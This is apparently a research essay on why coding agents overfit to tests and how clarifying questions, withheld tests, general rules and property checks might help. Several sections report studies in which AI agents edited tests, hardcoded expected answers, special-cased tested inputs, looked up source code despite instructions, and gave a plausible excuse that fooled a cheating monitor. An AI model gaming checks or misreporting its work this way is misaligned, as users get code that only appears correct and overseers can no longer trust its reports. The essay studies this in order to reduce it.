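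The Qwen Team also analyzed how engineers at its company responded to a coding assistant in their daily work. Of the engineers' replies after their opening requests, 20 percent expressed dissatisfaction. A language model classified 56.6 percent of these complaints as concerning errors in execution and 21.1 percent as concerning misunderstandings of the request. Better questions might have prevented many of the misunderstandings, but probably few of the execution errors. Neither figure measures overfitting well, because engineers can complain only about problems they notice, and code that passes every agreed test may give them no reason to look further.

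## Letting the agent stop and ask, and withholding some tests

Some agents already know what the user wants and write code just to fit the tests anyway, so telling them more about the user's intent won't help. Consulting the user might still change how such an agent behaves. If the agent can return a task to a person when it can't pass a test honestly, it has an alternative to writing code just to fit that test. And if it never sees some of the tests the user has confirmed, it can't fit its code to them.

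### Returning the task to a person

Users sometimes confirm a wrong test. When participants in the TiCoder study had to give the smallest number missing from [1,2,4,6], counting from 0, half answered 3 instead of 0. An agent given the written description and a test that expects 3 can't satisfy both. It can follow the description and fail the test, pass the test with code that contradicts the description, or point out the conflict.

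*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such conflicts on purpose. It used 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a one-off version, which changes a single expected output in the tests, and a conflicting version, which adds a copy of a test with a different expected output. A program that follows the description fails at least one test in either version, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating.

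The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with a report of the failed tests after each submission. Their instructions were not to edit the tests and, if a test contradicted the description, to stop and explain the problem. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

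The instructions said to stop, but the setup kept the agents going because each failed submission led to another report and another turn. Zhong and colleagues therefore let an agent that found an error in the task end the run by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the unaltered tasks fell only slightly, so the agents didn't often use this option to avoid tasks they could have done.

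The exit gave the agents no new information about the program, so the improvement must come from a change in their behavior. Part of it may be that an agent that leaves early has fewer chances to cheat. But across all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate only from 33 to 38 percent, a small change compared with the drops for GPT-5 and o3. By contrast, METR's request that o3 use only the intended methods had no visible effect, perhaps because it didn't give o3 another way to finish.

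Nobody replied to the agents when they stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have written the right program with a reply. The option to stop was also meant for errors in the task, not for valid tests that are too hard for the agent.

Some of the altered tasks were faulty as well. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. Agents probably can't pass most of these tasks by any method, so the published cheating rates may be somewhat too low.

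Letting the agent stop and ask also helps only if the agent recognizes the conflict. In one task, the agent had to stop Django, a web framework, from relying on outdated names for two database settings. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when a user supplied both the old and new names. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, and a second model monitoring for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Either way, asking the user which name should take priority would have resolved the conflict.

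### Instructions, and newer models

Zhong and colleagues also compared four sets of instructions. The loosest told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, and the second didn't mention passing them. The third asked the agent to point out flawed tests and prioritize writing a correct program. The strictest, which they used in their main experiments, told the agent to stop when it found a flawed test. The choice of instructions made no significant difference on unaltered contest problems but a very large difference on conflicting ones.

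The table shows the percentage of impossible tasks on which each model cheated. The last two rows come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They compare results without an instruction against reward hacking to results with an explicit one.

| Model | Tasks | Looser or no instruction (%) | Stricter instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Conflicting contest problems | 92 | 1 |
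| o3 | Conflicting contest problems | over 85 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | Conflicting SWE-bench tasks | 66 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Conflicting SWE-bench tasks | 55 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible coding problems | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's impossible coding problems | 37.5 | 20.0 |

For GPT-5, the strict instruction nearly eliminated cheating on short problems but lowered it by only 12 percentage points in real projects. Adding the option to stop lowered it by another 45 points in those projects. Instructions don't always help newer models. On Anthropic's impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the instruction against reward hacking reduced Mythos Preview's reward hacking rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6 percent) than without it (24.0 percent).

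*ProgramBench* (2026), in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, gives another example of an instruction that failed. When the models had internet access and were explicitly told not to cheat, a panel of nine model judges still flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20 to 36 percent of tasks, mostly for looking up source code. These rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of these models' tasks.

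*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models three times on each of 20 coding tasks and found attempts at reward hacking on 18 of them. More models tended to attempt it on harder tasks. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, perhaps because even cheating in a large project requires some understanding of it.

*Coding or Cheating?* also concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking users had reported in earlier ones. But in *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible contest problems, and that one plain instruction reduced this to 1 of 60. Ghosh also found that models disclosed what they had done when asked for a final report. Asking the agent what it did is therefore worthwhile, but users can't rely on the reply, as Ma and colleagues' GPT run with the nonexistent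 library shows.

The figures for the exit come from models released in 2025. Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks, so an exit could help them too, but that needs testing.

### Ambiguous requests and stored answers

Contradictory tests are probably less common in ordinary work than ambiguous requests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared ambiguous and unambiguous problems. They gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with ten minutes for each. Each agent could edit the problem description, its solution file, the visible tests and the script that ran them, all of which were in one folder. People reviewed every solution that an automatic check had flagged.

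In nine of the problems, the tests were stricter than the description or contradicted it. The table shows the number of problems on which each agent hardcoded answers to tests.

| Agent and model | Ambiguous problems (of 9) | Unambiguous problems (of 145) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0 |

Together, the agents did this in a third of their attempts at ambiguous problems and about 1 percent of the rest. This looks like strong evidence that ambiguity leads agents to cheat, and so that resolving it would reduce the cheating.

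At least some of the difference has a simpler explanation. Most of the ambiguous problems had several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one. In some, the accepted output followed an unstated rule, such as taking the first valid answer in alphabetical order. In others it was arbitrary, so an agent could hardly pass without hardcoding answers or changing the tests. If hardcoding was the only way to pass, the high rate is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when a request is merely unclear. Nine problems are also too few to compare those with an unstated rule to those with an arbitrary answer.

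A user could have helped in both situations. If the test depended on a hidden rule, the user could have stated it, and the agent could then have written a general program that passes. If the accepted output was arbitrary, no extra information would have made an honest pass possible, but the user could have said that any valid output was acceptable and had the test corrected. EvilGenie's agents had no user to ask, so we don't know whether they would have asked before hardcoding the answers.

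Gabor and colleagues found much more cheating on their ambiguous problems than Zhong and colleagues did on impossible contest problems. GPT-5's rate was 44 percent, compared with about 0 in ImpossibleBench, and Sonnet 4's was 33 percent, compared with about 5. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hardcode one of several correct answers than a plainly wrong one. ImpossibleBench's strict instructions may also account for some of the difference. If Gabor and colleagues are right, agents will overfit most readily to tests that are reasonable but too narrow, and a user could easily confirm such tests without noticing that they are too narrow.

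They also object that many of the cases ImpossibleBench counts as cheating are agents correcting a wrong test, which they consider arguably desirable. The objection is fair with respect to the program, which may then do what the description says. But if the user confirmed the test, an agent that corrects it without saying so has overruled the user, who may have meant the test and worded the description badly. Asking the user about the conflict lets them decide whether to change the test or the description.

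The 2026 version of EvilGenie added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a common test setup. Reward hacking showed no significant trend over time across all developers, though it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. Because the problems stayed the same while the models improved, Gabor and colleagues can't rule out that reward hacking now occurs on harder tasks instead.

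### Keeping some confirmed tests back

Withholding tests can catch a wrong program even if the agent is dishonest or doesn't notice a conflict. Suppose the user of the duplicates function confirms three tests: [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4], [5,5,5,6] gives [6], and [3,1,2,2] gives [3,1]. The agent sees only the first while it works, and the harness runs the other two on the finished program. The two withheld tests catch every wrong program considered earlier. The program with the stored answer and the one that drops only numbers occurring exactly twice both fail on [5,5,5,6]. The one that sorts its output fails on [3,1,2,2].

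However, an honest agent might write the "exactly twice" program because nothing it has seen rules it out. If it had seen the test with three fives, it would probably have written the right program. Withholding a test makes it better evidence about the finished code, but the agent can't use it as guidance while writing that code.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents on SWE-bench, cheating fell to nearly zero, but performance on the unaltered tasks fell too. When they let agents read the tests but restored the original test files before scoring, performance on the unaltered tasks recovered. Restoring the files also greatly reduced successful cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that treated the tested cases specially.

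Hiding the tests made cheating almost impossible, because an agent that has never seen an altered test is unlikely to produce the wrong output that test requires. The near-zero cheating rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agents became more honest. Hiding only some of the tests might preserve most of the guidance they provide, but Zhong and colleagues hid all of them, so their experiment doesn't measure this.

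A few withheld tests can catch frequent errors but not rare ones. If a program is wrong on a fifth of the inputs it will receive, five tests drawn at random from those inputs have a 67 percent chance of detecting a failure. But the program must pass about 60 unseen tests before the user can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is at most 5 percent. If the harness shows the agent a withheld test that the program failed, that test is no longer unseen, and the user needs to confirm a new one to replace it.

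Withholding tests also conflicts with the usual form of clarification. When a coding agent proposes a test and the user accepts it, the agent has seen both the input and the output, so that test can't be withheld. A separate program could propose the withheld tests, or the agent could propose only the inputs while the harness hides the user's answers to some of them from the agent. With the second approach, the agent can't store the withheld outputs, but it knows which inputs the final check may use.

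In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues withheld 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one withheld test. Seven contained hardcoded answers, and three used narrow methods that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. These four are false alarms if the goal is to detect reward hacking, but a user would want to know about them too.

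In three other cases, a narrow solution from Claude Code also passed the held-out tests. The researchers attribute this to poorly chosen tests. They drew the held-out tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so both sets were likely to miss the same inputs. One hardcoded program from each agent also passed every test for an ambiguous problem. Agents often mixed stored answers with general code, and the general code could handle many inputs the agents hadn't seen. Held-out tests are more useful if they differ in kind from the visible ones, as in SpecBench, where they combine features.

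Another option is to have a language model review the code. Gabor and colleagues found this more effective than held-out tests. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known reward hacking. But that study used short contest programs. In ImpossibleBench, the monitoring models caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on contest problems and only 42 to 65 percent in the larger SWE-bench projects. A reviewer also judges the code against the written request, so unlike a withheld test that the user has confirmed, it can't detect a misreading that it shares with the agent.

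### Who chooses the questions

All these checks are weaker if the agent decides what to ask. An agent that has written a function keeping one copy of each number could ask the user to confirm that the input [1,2,3] should return [1,2,3] and that [4] should return [4]. The user would rightly accept both, but neither question covers what should happen to repeated numbers. Withholding these tests wouldn't help, because the function passes them.

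This needn't be deliberate. An agent that has never considered the other reading won't think to ask about it, just as nobody asked Carlini whether his compiler should reject invalid programs. But training could make the problem worse if it rewards questions for something other than their value to the user.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, examined one version of this risk. InfoPO trains agents by trial and error to ask about missing information. It rewards a question according to how much the reply affects what the agent does next. For each token (a short piece of text) in the agent's next action, it compares the probability the model gives that token with the reply in view and with the phrase "No information found" in its place:

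reward = average of [log(probability with the reply) − log(probability without it)]

Suppose the agent asks which reading of the duplicates request is right, learns that the user wants every copy removed, and writes the code. If each token of that code has a probability of 0.6 with the reply and 0.3 without it, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the agent instead asks whether there is anything else and the user says no, the reply probably barely changes the code's probability, so the reward is close to zero.

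The formula measures how much the reply influences the agent, not whether the reply brings the program closer to what the user wants. A long, irrelevant reply might also change the next action, so an agent could learn to ask broad questions just to earn the reward. To try to prevent this, InfoPO also scores how well the agent completes the task. It compares five attempts at the same task, and the more their task scores differ, the less weight it gives the question reward. Kong and colleagues compared this method with a version that kept the weight fixed. They counted a question as targeted if it asked for a specific detail the task required, such as an order number, and as broad if it was like "Could you tell me more?"

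| | Adjusted weight | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top tenth of turns by reward (%) | 58.8 | 32.3 |
| Broad questions among the top tenth of turns by reward (%) | 12.4 | 31.2 |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for a broad question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the fixed weight, broad questions received more reward on average than targeted ones, and conversations grew longer. A reward for asking questions can therefore encourage poor ones, and the task score helps limit this. When Kong and colleagues trained a small Qwen model without the task score, the share of hidden tests the model passed on a collaborative programming benchmark fell from 55.3 to 34.5 percent.

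Those hidden tests existed before the agent asked anything. If the task score came only from tests the user had confirmed in reply to the agent's questions, the agent would influence both parts of its reward. It could score well by asking specific questions about behavior it found easy to implement. Kong and colleagues' check wouldn't detect this, because a precise question about a minor detail still counts as targeted. Their results come from small models with simulated users, so they don't establish how often a capable coding agent would choose questions this way.

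The obvious remedy is to have something other than the agent choose at least some of the questions. TiCoder picked tests with a fixed formula, although the model wrote the candidates. Edwards and Schuster had a separate agent look for missing information. A separate model has no code of its own to bias its questions, but it may misread the task in the same way as the agent.

Users can also provide inputs from their own work. Someone who wants duplicates removed might have several real lists at hand that the agent didn't choose and doesn't need to see. The harness could run the finished program on these lists and ask the user to accept or reject each result. The user then wouldn't have to work out the outputs themselves, a step that led to many of the mistakes in the studies of TiCoder and Socrates. However, the user may accept a plausible wrong output just because the program produced it.

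## Confirming general rules instead of single examples

The proof that a program can pass every confirmed test and still be wrong assumes that each of the user's answers covers only one input. But a user can confirm a rule, such as "every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input", which applies to lists of any length. One answer then covers infinitely many inputs, so a program can no longer pass just by looking up stored outputs in a table.

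### From tests to complete specifications

Lahiri uses the term intent formalization for turning a user's informal intent into statements that a computer can check. He describes four kinds:

| Kind of statement | How a computer checks it | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Runs the program on the test's input | One |
| Assertion | Evaluates a condition each time the program runs | Every input the program receives |
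| Machine-checked contract | Proves that the code satisfies the contract | All valid inputs |
| Specification in a specialized language | Generates the code from the specification | All valid inputs |

An assertion stops the program with an error if its condition is false. A postcondition is an assertion that describes a function's correct outputs, while a precondition states which inputs are valid. Tests and assertions work in any common programming language, but machine-checked contracts need a language such as Dafny, which comes with a prover. Writing these contracts takes considerable expertise, and automated methods may produce incorrect ones, as *AuXSpec* (2026) points out.

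This approach goes furthest with specialized languages, where a compiler can generate the program from the specification. In Microsoft's 3DGen project, language models translated the written standards for 20 network formats into such a language, and a verified compiler generated the programs that read those formats. Here the agent doesn't write a separate program that it could overfit to the specification, but the specification can still misstate what the user wants.

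### A rule for the duplicates function

For the user who wants repeated numbers dropped, Lahiri writes the rule as two assertions in Python. The first requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The second requires the result to include every number that occurs exactly once in the input. The confirmed test on [1,2,3,2,4] ruled out only the program that keeps one copy of each number. The rule also excludes two of the three wrong programs that passed:

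| Wrong program | Passes the confirmed test? | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy of each number | No | No, [5,5,5,6] gives [5,6] |
| Drop numbers that occur exactly twice | Yes | No, [5,5,5,6] gives [5,5,5,6] |
| Return the stored answer, otherwise keep one copy | Yes | No, [5,5,5,6] gives [5,6] |
| Drop every number that repeats, then sort | Yes | Yes |

The sorting program survives because the rule doesn't mention order. The rule also doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the result, so [1,1,3,4] would satisfy it for the input [1,2,3,2,4]. Both problems disappear if the result has to equal this Python expression, where "numbers" is the input list:

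```
[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

But that expression is already a complete program for the task, so a user who can check it could just as easily check the code. Rules save more effort when they are much simpler than the program. A sorting function, for example, must return the same elements in non-decreasing order, and a user can confirm that rule without understanding any sorting algorithm.

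### Checking a rule on generated inputs

Without a prover, someone still has to run the program to find out whether it follows the rule. Property-based testing automates this by checking the rule, called a property, on many generated inputs. It needs a property, a generator of valid inputs and an oracle that decides whether the program behaved correctly (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*).

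Confirming general rules makes statistical guarantees much more practical. Few users would answer 60 questions about single lists, but once they have confirmed a rule, a computer can check whether the code follows it on thousands of lists. If the harness generates new lists for every check, the agent also can't store the outputs in advance.

Whether random tests catch a wrong program depends largely on the generator. Suppose it makes lists of five random numbers. If the numbers range from one to a million, only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, so the program that keeps one copy would almost always pass. If they range from 1 to 10, about 70 percent of lists contain a repeat, and about 9 percent contain some number at least three times. A hundred lists from the smaller range would almost certainly expose the program that drops only numbers occurring exactly twice.

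Models can write useful properties for large programs too. Naziri and colleagues used two model-based tools to test ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which described bugs that other people had already reported. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. Nobody had confirmed the properties beforehand, so the maintainers had to decide whether each violation was a bug.

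### Rules that are true but too weak

A specification is sound if correct behavior never violates it, and complete if incorrect behavior always does. A rule can be sound but far from complete. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two arrays share. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and no element to appear twice. Human reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it for any two arrays.

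Lahiri found the weakness by changing the expected outputs of tests. For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the correct output is [4,5]. Changing it to [6] violated the specification, as it should, but changing it to [4] or [5] did not. His measure of completeness is:

completeness = altered outputs that violate the specification / all altered outputs tried

This specification scored 0.6 with up to five altered outputs per test. Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" corrects the specification, because the result must then contain every shared element.

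Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. The scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' ratings, but at least two more specifications rated "strong" were too weak. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so a result of one million would satisfy it for [1,2,3]. The tool also exposed mistakes in three sets of tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25.

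The same method can be tried on the duplicates rule, using the confirmed test on [1,2,3,2,4]:

| Altered output | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|
| [1,3] | No, 4 is missing |
| [1,2,3,4] | No, 2 occurs twice in the input |
| [1,3,4,7] | No, 7 isn't in the input |
| [1,1,3,4] | Yes |
| [4,3,1] | Yes |

The completeness score is again 0.6, but it depends on the choice of altered outputs. Lahiri's tool changed lists only by dropping an element or inserting a random number. Those changes would usually give the duplicates rule a perfect score, because they never reorder the list and would rarely insert a number already in it. Lahiri has since written that altered outputs should reflect the mistakes people and AI systems actually make.

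An altered output that satisfies the rule may still be correct. In the shared-elements example, Lahiri accepts [5,4] as well as [4,5]. Whether [4,3,1] is acceptable for the duplicates request depends on whether the user cares about order, so it is worth asking. A user who rejects [4,3,1] shows that the rule is incomplete without having to read the rule.

Weak rules can also make shortcuts easier. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) presents the first of the two assertions alone as a correct rule for the duplicates request. A function that returns an empty list for every input satisfies this rule, however many lists the harness generates. That function is shorter than a table of stored answers and can be written without knowing the tests.

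A model that misreads a request may write the wrong rule as easily as the wrong program. One task in Lahiri's dataset was to remove every copy of any duplicated value, but GPT-4 wrote a specification that kept one copy of each. The reviewers recognized the error, but a single correct test can also reveal it automatically. Lahiri therefore sees tests and rules as complementary.

### Model-written rules and real bugs

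Lahiri reports that model-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of past bugs from Java projects. The figure comes from Endres and colleagues, who studied 525 of these bugs. For each affected function, GPT-4 and a smaller open model, StarChat, each wrote ten postconditions from the comments alone and ten from the comments and the faulty code, for a total of 33,600.

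A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed all the existing tests on the repaired code and failed at least one on the faulty code. By this standard, the models' postconditions caught 64 bugs, or 12.2 percent, across all four setups combined. The best single setup, GPT-4 given the faulty code, caught 47, or 9 percent.

Using postconditions on new code would be harder. The tests already included inputs that triggered each bug, and the researchers used the repaired code to identify valid postconditions. Even in the best setup, only 39 percent of postconditions compiled and passed the tests on the repaired code. A user writing a new program has no repaired version, so they would have to screen out the invalid postconditions themselves.

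In a separate experiment on short Python functions, Endres and colleagues found a trade-off between how often GPT-4's postconditions were correct and how many faulty programs they caught. When they asked GPT-4 to capture a function's whole behavior, 63 percent of its postconditions were correct, and the correct ones caught 85 percent of faulty programs on average. When they asked for only one aspect of the behavior, 77 percent were correct, but the correct ones caught only 52 percent on average.

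In a sample of 900 postconditions, the most common kind of check was on the output's type, such as whether it was an integer. These checks caught 27 percent of faulty programs on average, while checks that part of the output equaled a particular expression caught 89 percent. An agent that proposes its own rules could easily get approval for type checks that are true, yet learn little from them about what the user wants.

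### Revising code to satisfy rules

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had models revise code to satisfy properties and evaluated the result with hidden tests. One model writes a program, and a second writes properties based on the problem description. The system discards any property that contradicts the problem's visible tests, then looks for inputs on which the program violates the remaining properties. It gives the first model the shortest such input and the violated property, and allows up to five revisions.

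On LiveCodeBench's contest problems, this raised the share of programs that passed the hidden tests from 64.4 to 76.5 percent for a DeepSeek model and from 63.1 to 75.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Revision alone explains much of the gain, since the best rival method in the main comparison reached 73.6 percent with the DeepSeek model and 72.8 percent with Claude in the same number of attempts.

He et al. also compared rules and examples more directly. After a program failed a visible test, they described the failure to the model either as a wrong output or as a violation of a general property, and allowed one revision. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, the success rate rose from 28.1 percent to 32.0 percent with feedback about the output, or to 36.2 percent with feedback about the property. This fits Liang et al.'s finding that models follow a rule stated in words more reliably than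 one they have to infer from examples.

The properties were not always reliable. Adding them accounted for 1.3 percentage points of the DeepSeek model's improvement, and discarding those that contradicted the visible tests accounted for another 3.1. User-confirmed tests could screen proposed rules in the same way.

Many of the properties were also incomplete. Before any revision, 25.3 percent of the DeepSeek model's programs gave wrong answers. When He and colleagues added the property checks, 12.6 percent of all the programs gave wrong answers without violating any property on the inputs tried. About half of the wrong programs therefore passed the checks, even though they had been written before the properties were applied. An agent that deliberately looked for weaknesses in the properties might produce such programs more often.

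No user confirmed these properties, and contest problems usually state their requirements in full. The experiment therefore shows that rules can help a model correct its code, but not that a user's approval adds anything. Lahiri also acknowledges that it's unclear what a postcondition should mean for software such as an asynchronous event handler. Some requirements, such as the reusable library that agents neglected in Ma and colleagues' experiment, don't concern outputs.

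### How well people judge rules

People also have to understand the rules they confirm. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, short functions with model-written postconditions. Participants could assume the functions were right and had to decide whether each postcondition described its function correctly.

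Participants recognized 74 percent of the correct postconditions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better. Explanations in ordinary language didn't improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of the postcondition made participants more confident than no explanation did, but not more accurate.

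The largest difference was on a function that finds the common elements of two lists. 92 percent of participants who saw its correct postcondition accepted it, but only 10 percent of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect one looks reasonable but fails some correct results when an input list contains repeats. An empty list satisfies the "correct" one, which is the same flaw as in the specification in Lahiri's case. Kaufman and Murali counted a postcondition as correct if it was sound, and asked participants separately to rate how complete it was. Those ratings correlated only weakly with the share of faulty programs each postcondition could detect (a coefficient of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement).

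In intent clarification, accepting a rule that is too weak may be worse than accepting an unsound one. A weak rule lets wrong programs pass without warning, whereas an unsound rule will eventually fail a correct program, which gives the user a reason to recheck the rule.

No study appears to directly compare how well people judge rules and examples. The students who tried Socrates did well on its multiple-choice questions, but they had different tasks and questions. *SpecSyn* (2026) reports that 17 graduate students rated its machine-written specifications about as highly as reference ones. But high ratings don't establish that people would notice a mistake, since Kaufman and Murali's participants were just as confident when they were wrong.

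Kaufman and Murali also asked ten programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants decided that a postcondition was wrong, they worked through an example that violated it. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a mistake and used the example to confirm it. A tool could find such examples before the user suspects a mistake, and ask about the rule together with an example such as an empty list or a reordered result.

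## How much users must answer as tasks grow longer

Answering each question takes time, and an agent building a whole system makes thousands of choices that the request doesn't cover, so the user can't confirm them all. Clarification is therefore practical on long tasks only if a few answers are enough and the agent asks the right questions.

### What confirming everything would cost

Suppose a user confirms two tests for every function in a 19,500-line system, where each function has 20 lines and each confirmation takes 30 seconds. The system would have 975 functions, so the user would confirm 1,950 tests, which would take about 16 hours. If the user erred as often as the students who answered Socrates's multiple-choice questions, about 220 of those answers would be wrong. Thirty seconds may be too little, since programmers in the TiCoder study spent nearly five minutes on a task that included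 two such answers.

Each of these tests would cover only one function, but the failures in SpecBench came mostly from features that didn't work together. The gap also grew with the size of the program. A system with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and one test for each would take another 11 hours. With 40 features, there are 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and the tests would take about 89 hours.

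Most choices don't need an answer from the user. Many are conventional, such as closing a file after reading it, and in an existing project the surrounding code often shows what to do. One answer can also settle the same choice in many functions. If the user says to store all times in UTC, that applies wherever the code stores a time. The agent can then save its questions for choices that are both uncertain and important.

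### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule weighs the cost of guessing against the cost of asking:

ask if p × C > I

Here p is the chance that the answer would change the work, C is the loss from a wrong guess, and I is the loss from interrupting the user. The rule applies value-of-information theory, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces to work by Lindley and Howard in the 1950s and 1960s.

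If a wrong guess would cause 120 minutes of rework and an interruption takes 5 minutes, the agent should ask only when the chance that the answer will change the work is above 5/120, or about 4 percent. At a 20 percent chance, guessing would cause an average of 24 minutes of rework, compared with 2.4 minutes at a 2 percent chance.

Grouping questions can justify an interruption that no single question would. With three separate choices that each carry a 2 percent risk, the expected total loss is 7.2 minutes, which is more than the 5 minutes it takes to ask about all three at once. If the user can usefully answer only half the agent's questions, interruptions are harder to justify, and the break-even chance doubles to about 8 percent.

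The agent has to estimate these quantities, and it will put p near zero for any misreading it hasn't considered. The rule helps against overfitting only when C measures the harm to the user. If the agent cares only about passing the visible tests, it has no reason to ask when those tests wouldn't detect a wrong guess. For actions such as deleting data, the harm to the user can be far greater than any amount of rework, so even a small chance of error justifies a question.

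### Why longer tasks raise the stakes

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These figures describe task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. METR's tests involve no human interaction, so they don't measure how many answers a user would have to give.

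On a longer task, the agent can build more on top of a wrong guess before anyone notices. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. If a question interrupts the user for 5 minutes, asking breaks even at a 50 percent chance of a mistake when the mistake would waste 10 minutes, but at only 0.4 percent when it would waste 20 hours. The rule therefore justifies asking about unlikely misreadings when a lot of later work depends on them. A choice that affects only one function may still be quick to correct, even in a long project.

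Long tasks also involve decisions that nobody could foresee at the start. *SWE-Clar* examined conversations between real clients and freelancers on Upwork. On average, 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, although the timestamps don't show whether the freelancer had started coding by then. Early questions can apparently settle much of what is missing, but some requirements may become clear only once there is something to look at.

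### Fewer, better questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small language model, Clariti, to get more useful information from each question. They first removed different kinds of information from issues in SWE-bench Verified, which lowered an agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Losing error information, such as an error message or a record of where the program crashed, best predicted failure, but the confidence intervals for the different kinds of information overlapped, so the ranking is uncertain.

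In training, Clariti earned rewards for four properties of its questions:

- The issue didn't already contain the answers.
- The questions were specific to the issue and didn't repeat one another.
- The user could be expected to know the answers, which in practice meant that the complete issue contained them.
- The questions targeted the kinds of information that best predicted success.

The researchers then tested Clariti on 250 incomplete issues. Clariti asked its questions in one round, a simulated user answered them using the complete version of the issue, and a separate agent wrote the code.

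| Source of questions | Issues resolved (%) | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Complete issue provided | 41.6 | 0 |

Clariti led GPT-5 by only three issues, so the two did about equally well, but Clariti asked 41 percent fewer questions. Error information was the subject of 26 percent of Clariti's questions and 10 percent of GPT-5's. On one issue where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, Clariti asked none.

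Even so, the simulated user could answer only about 37 percent of each model's questions. In the example with 120 minutes of rework, that answer rate would raise the break-even chance from 4 to about 11 percent.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that as GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked more questions, success leveled off and the share of answerable questions fell. They suggest the extra questions fill the agent's prompt with useless material. But a model may ask more questions about vaguer issues, which are harder to resolve anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove the extra questions did harm.

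The evidence that unanswerable questions actively harm performance is also less clear than the researchers claim. When they trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 percent, barely better than asking nothing. But the share of answerable questions had dropped only from 37 to 34 percent, and an earlier version of Clariti with a share of 38 percent did no better, so answerability alone can't account for these results.

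### Whole projects

Agents in *ICAE-Bench* had a larger task than repairing one issue. They rebuilt 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages from short, vague product requests. Each request left slightly more than 20 points open on average. Agents could ask 16 questions, and each reply could settle up to three points, so well-chosen questions could have covered them all.

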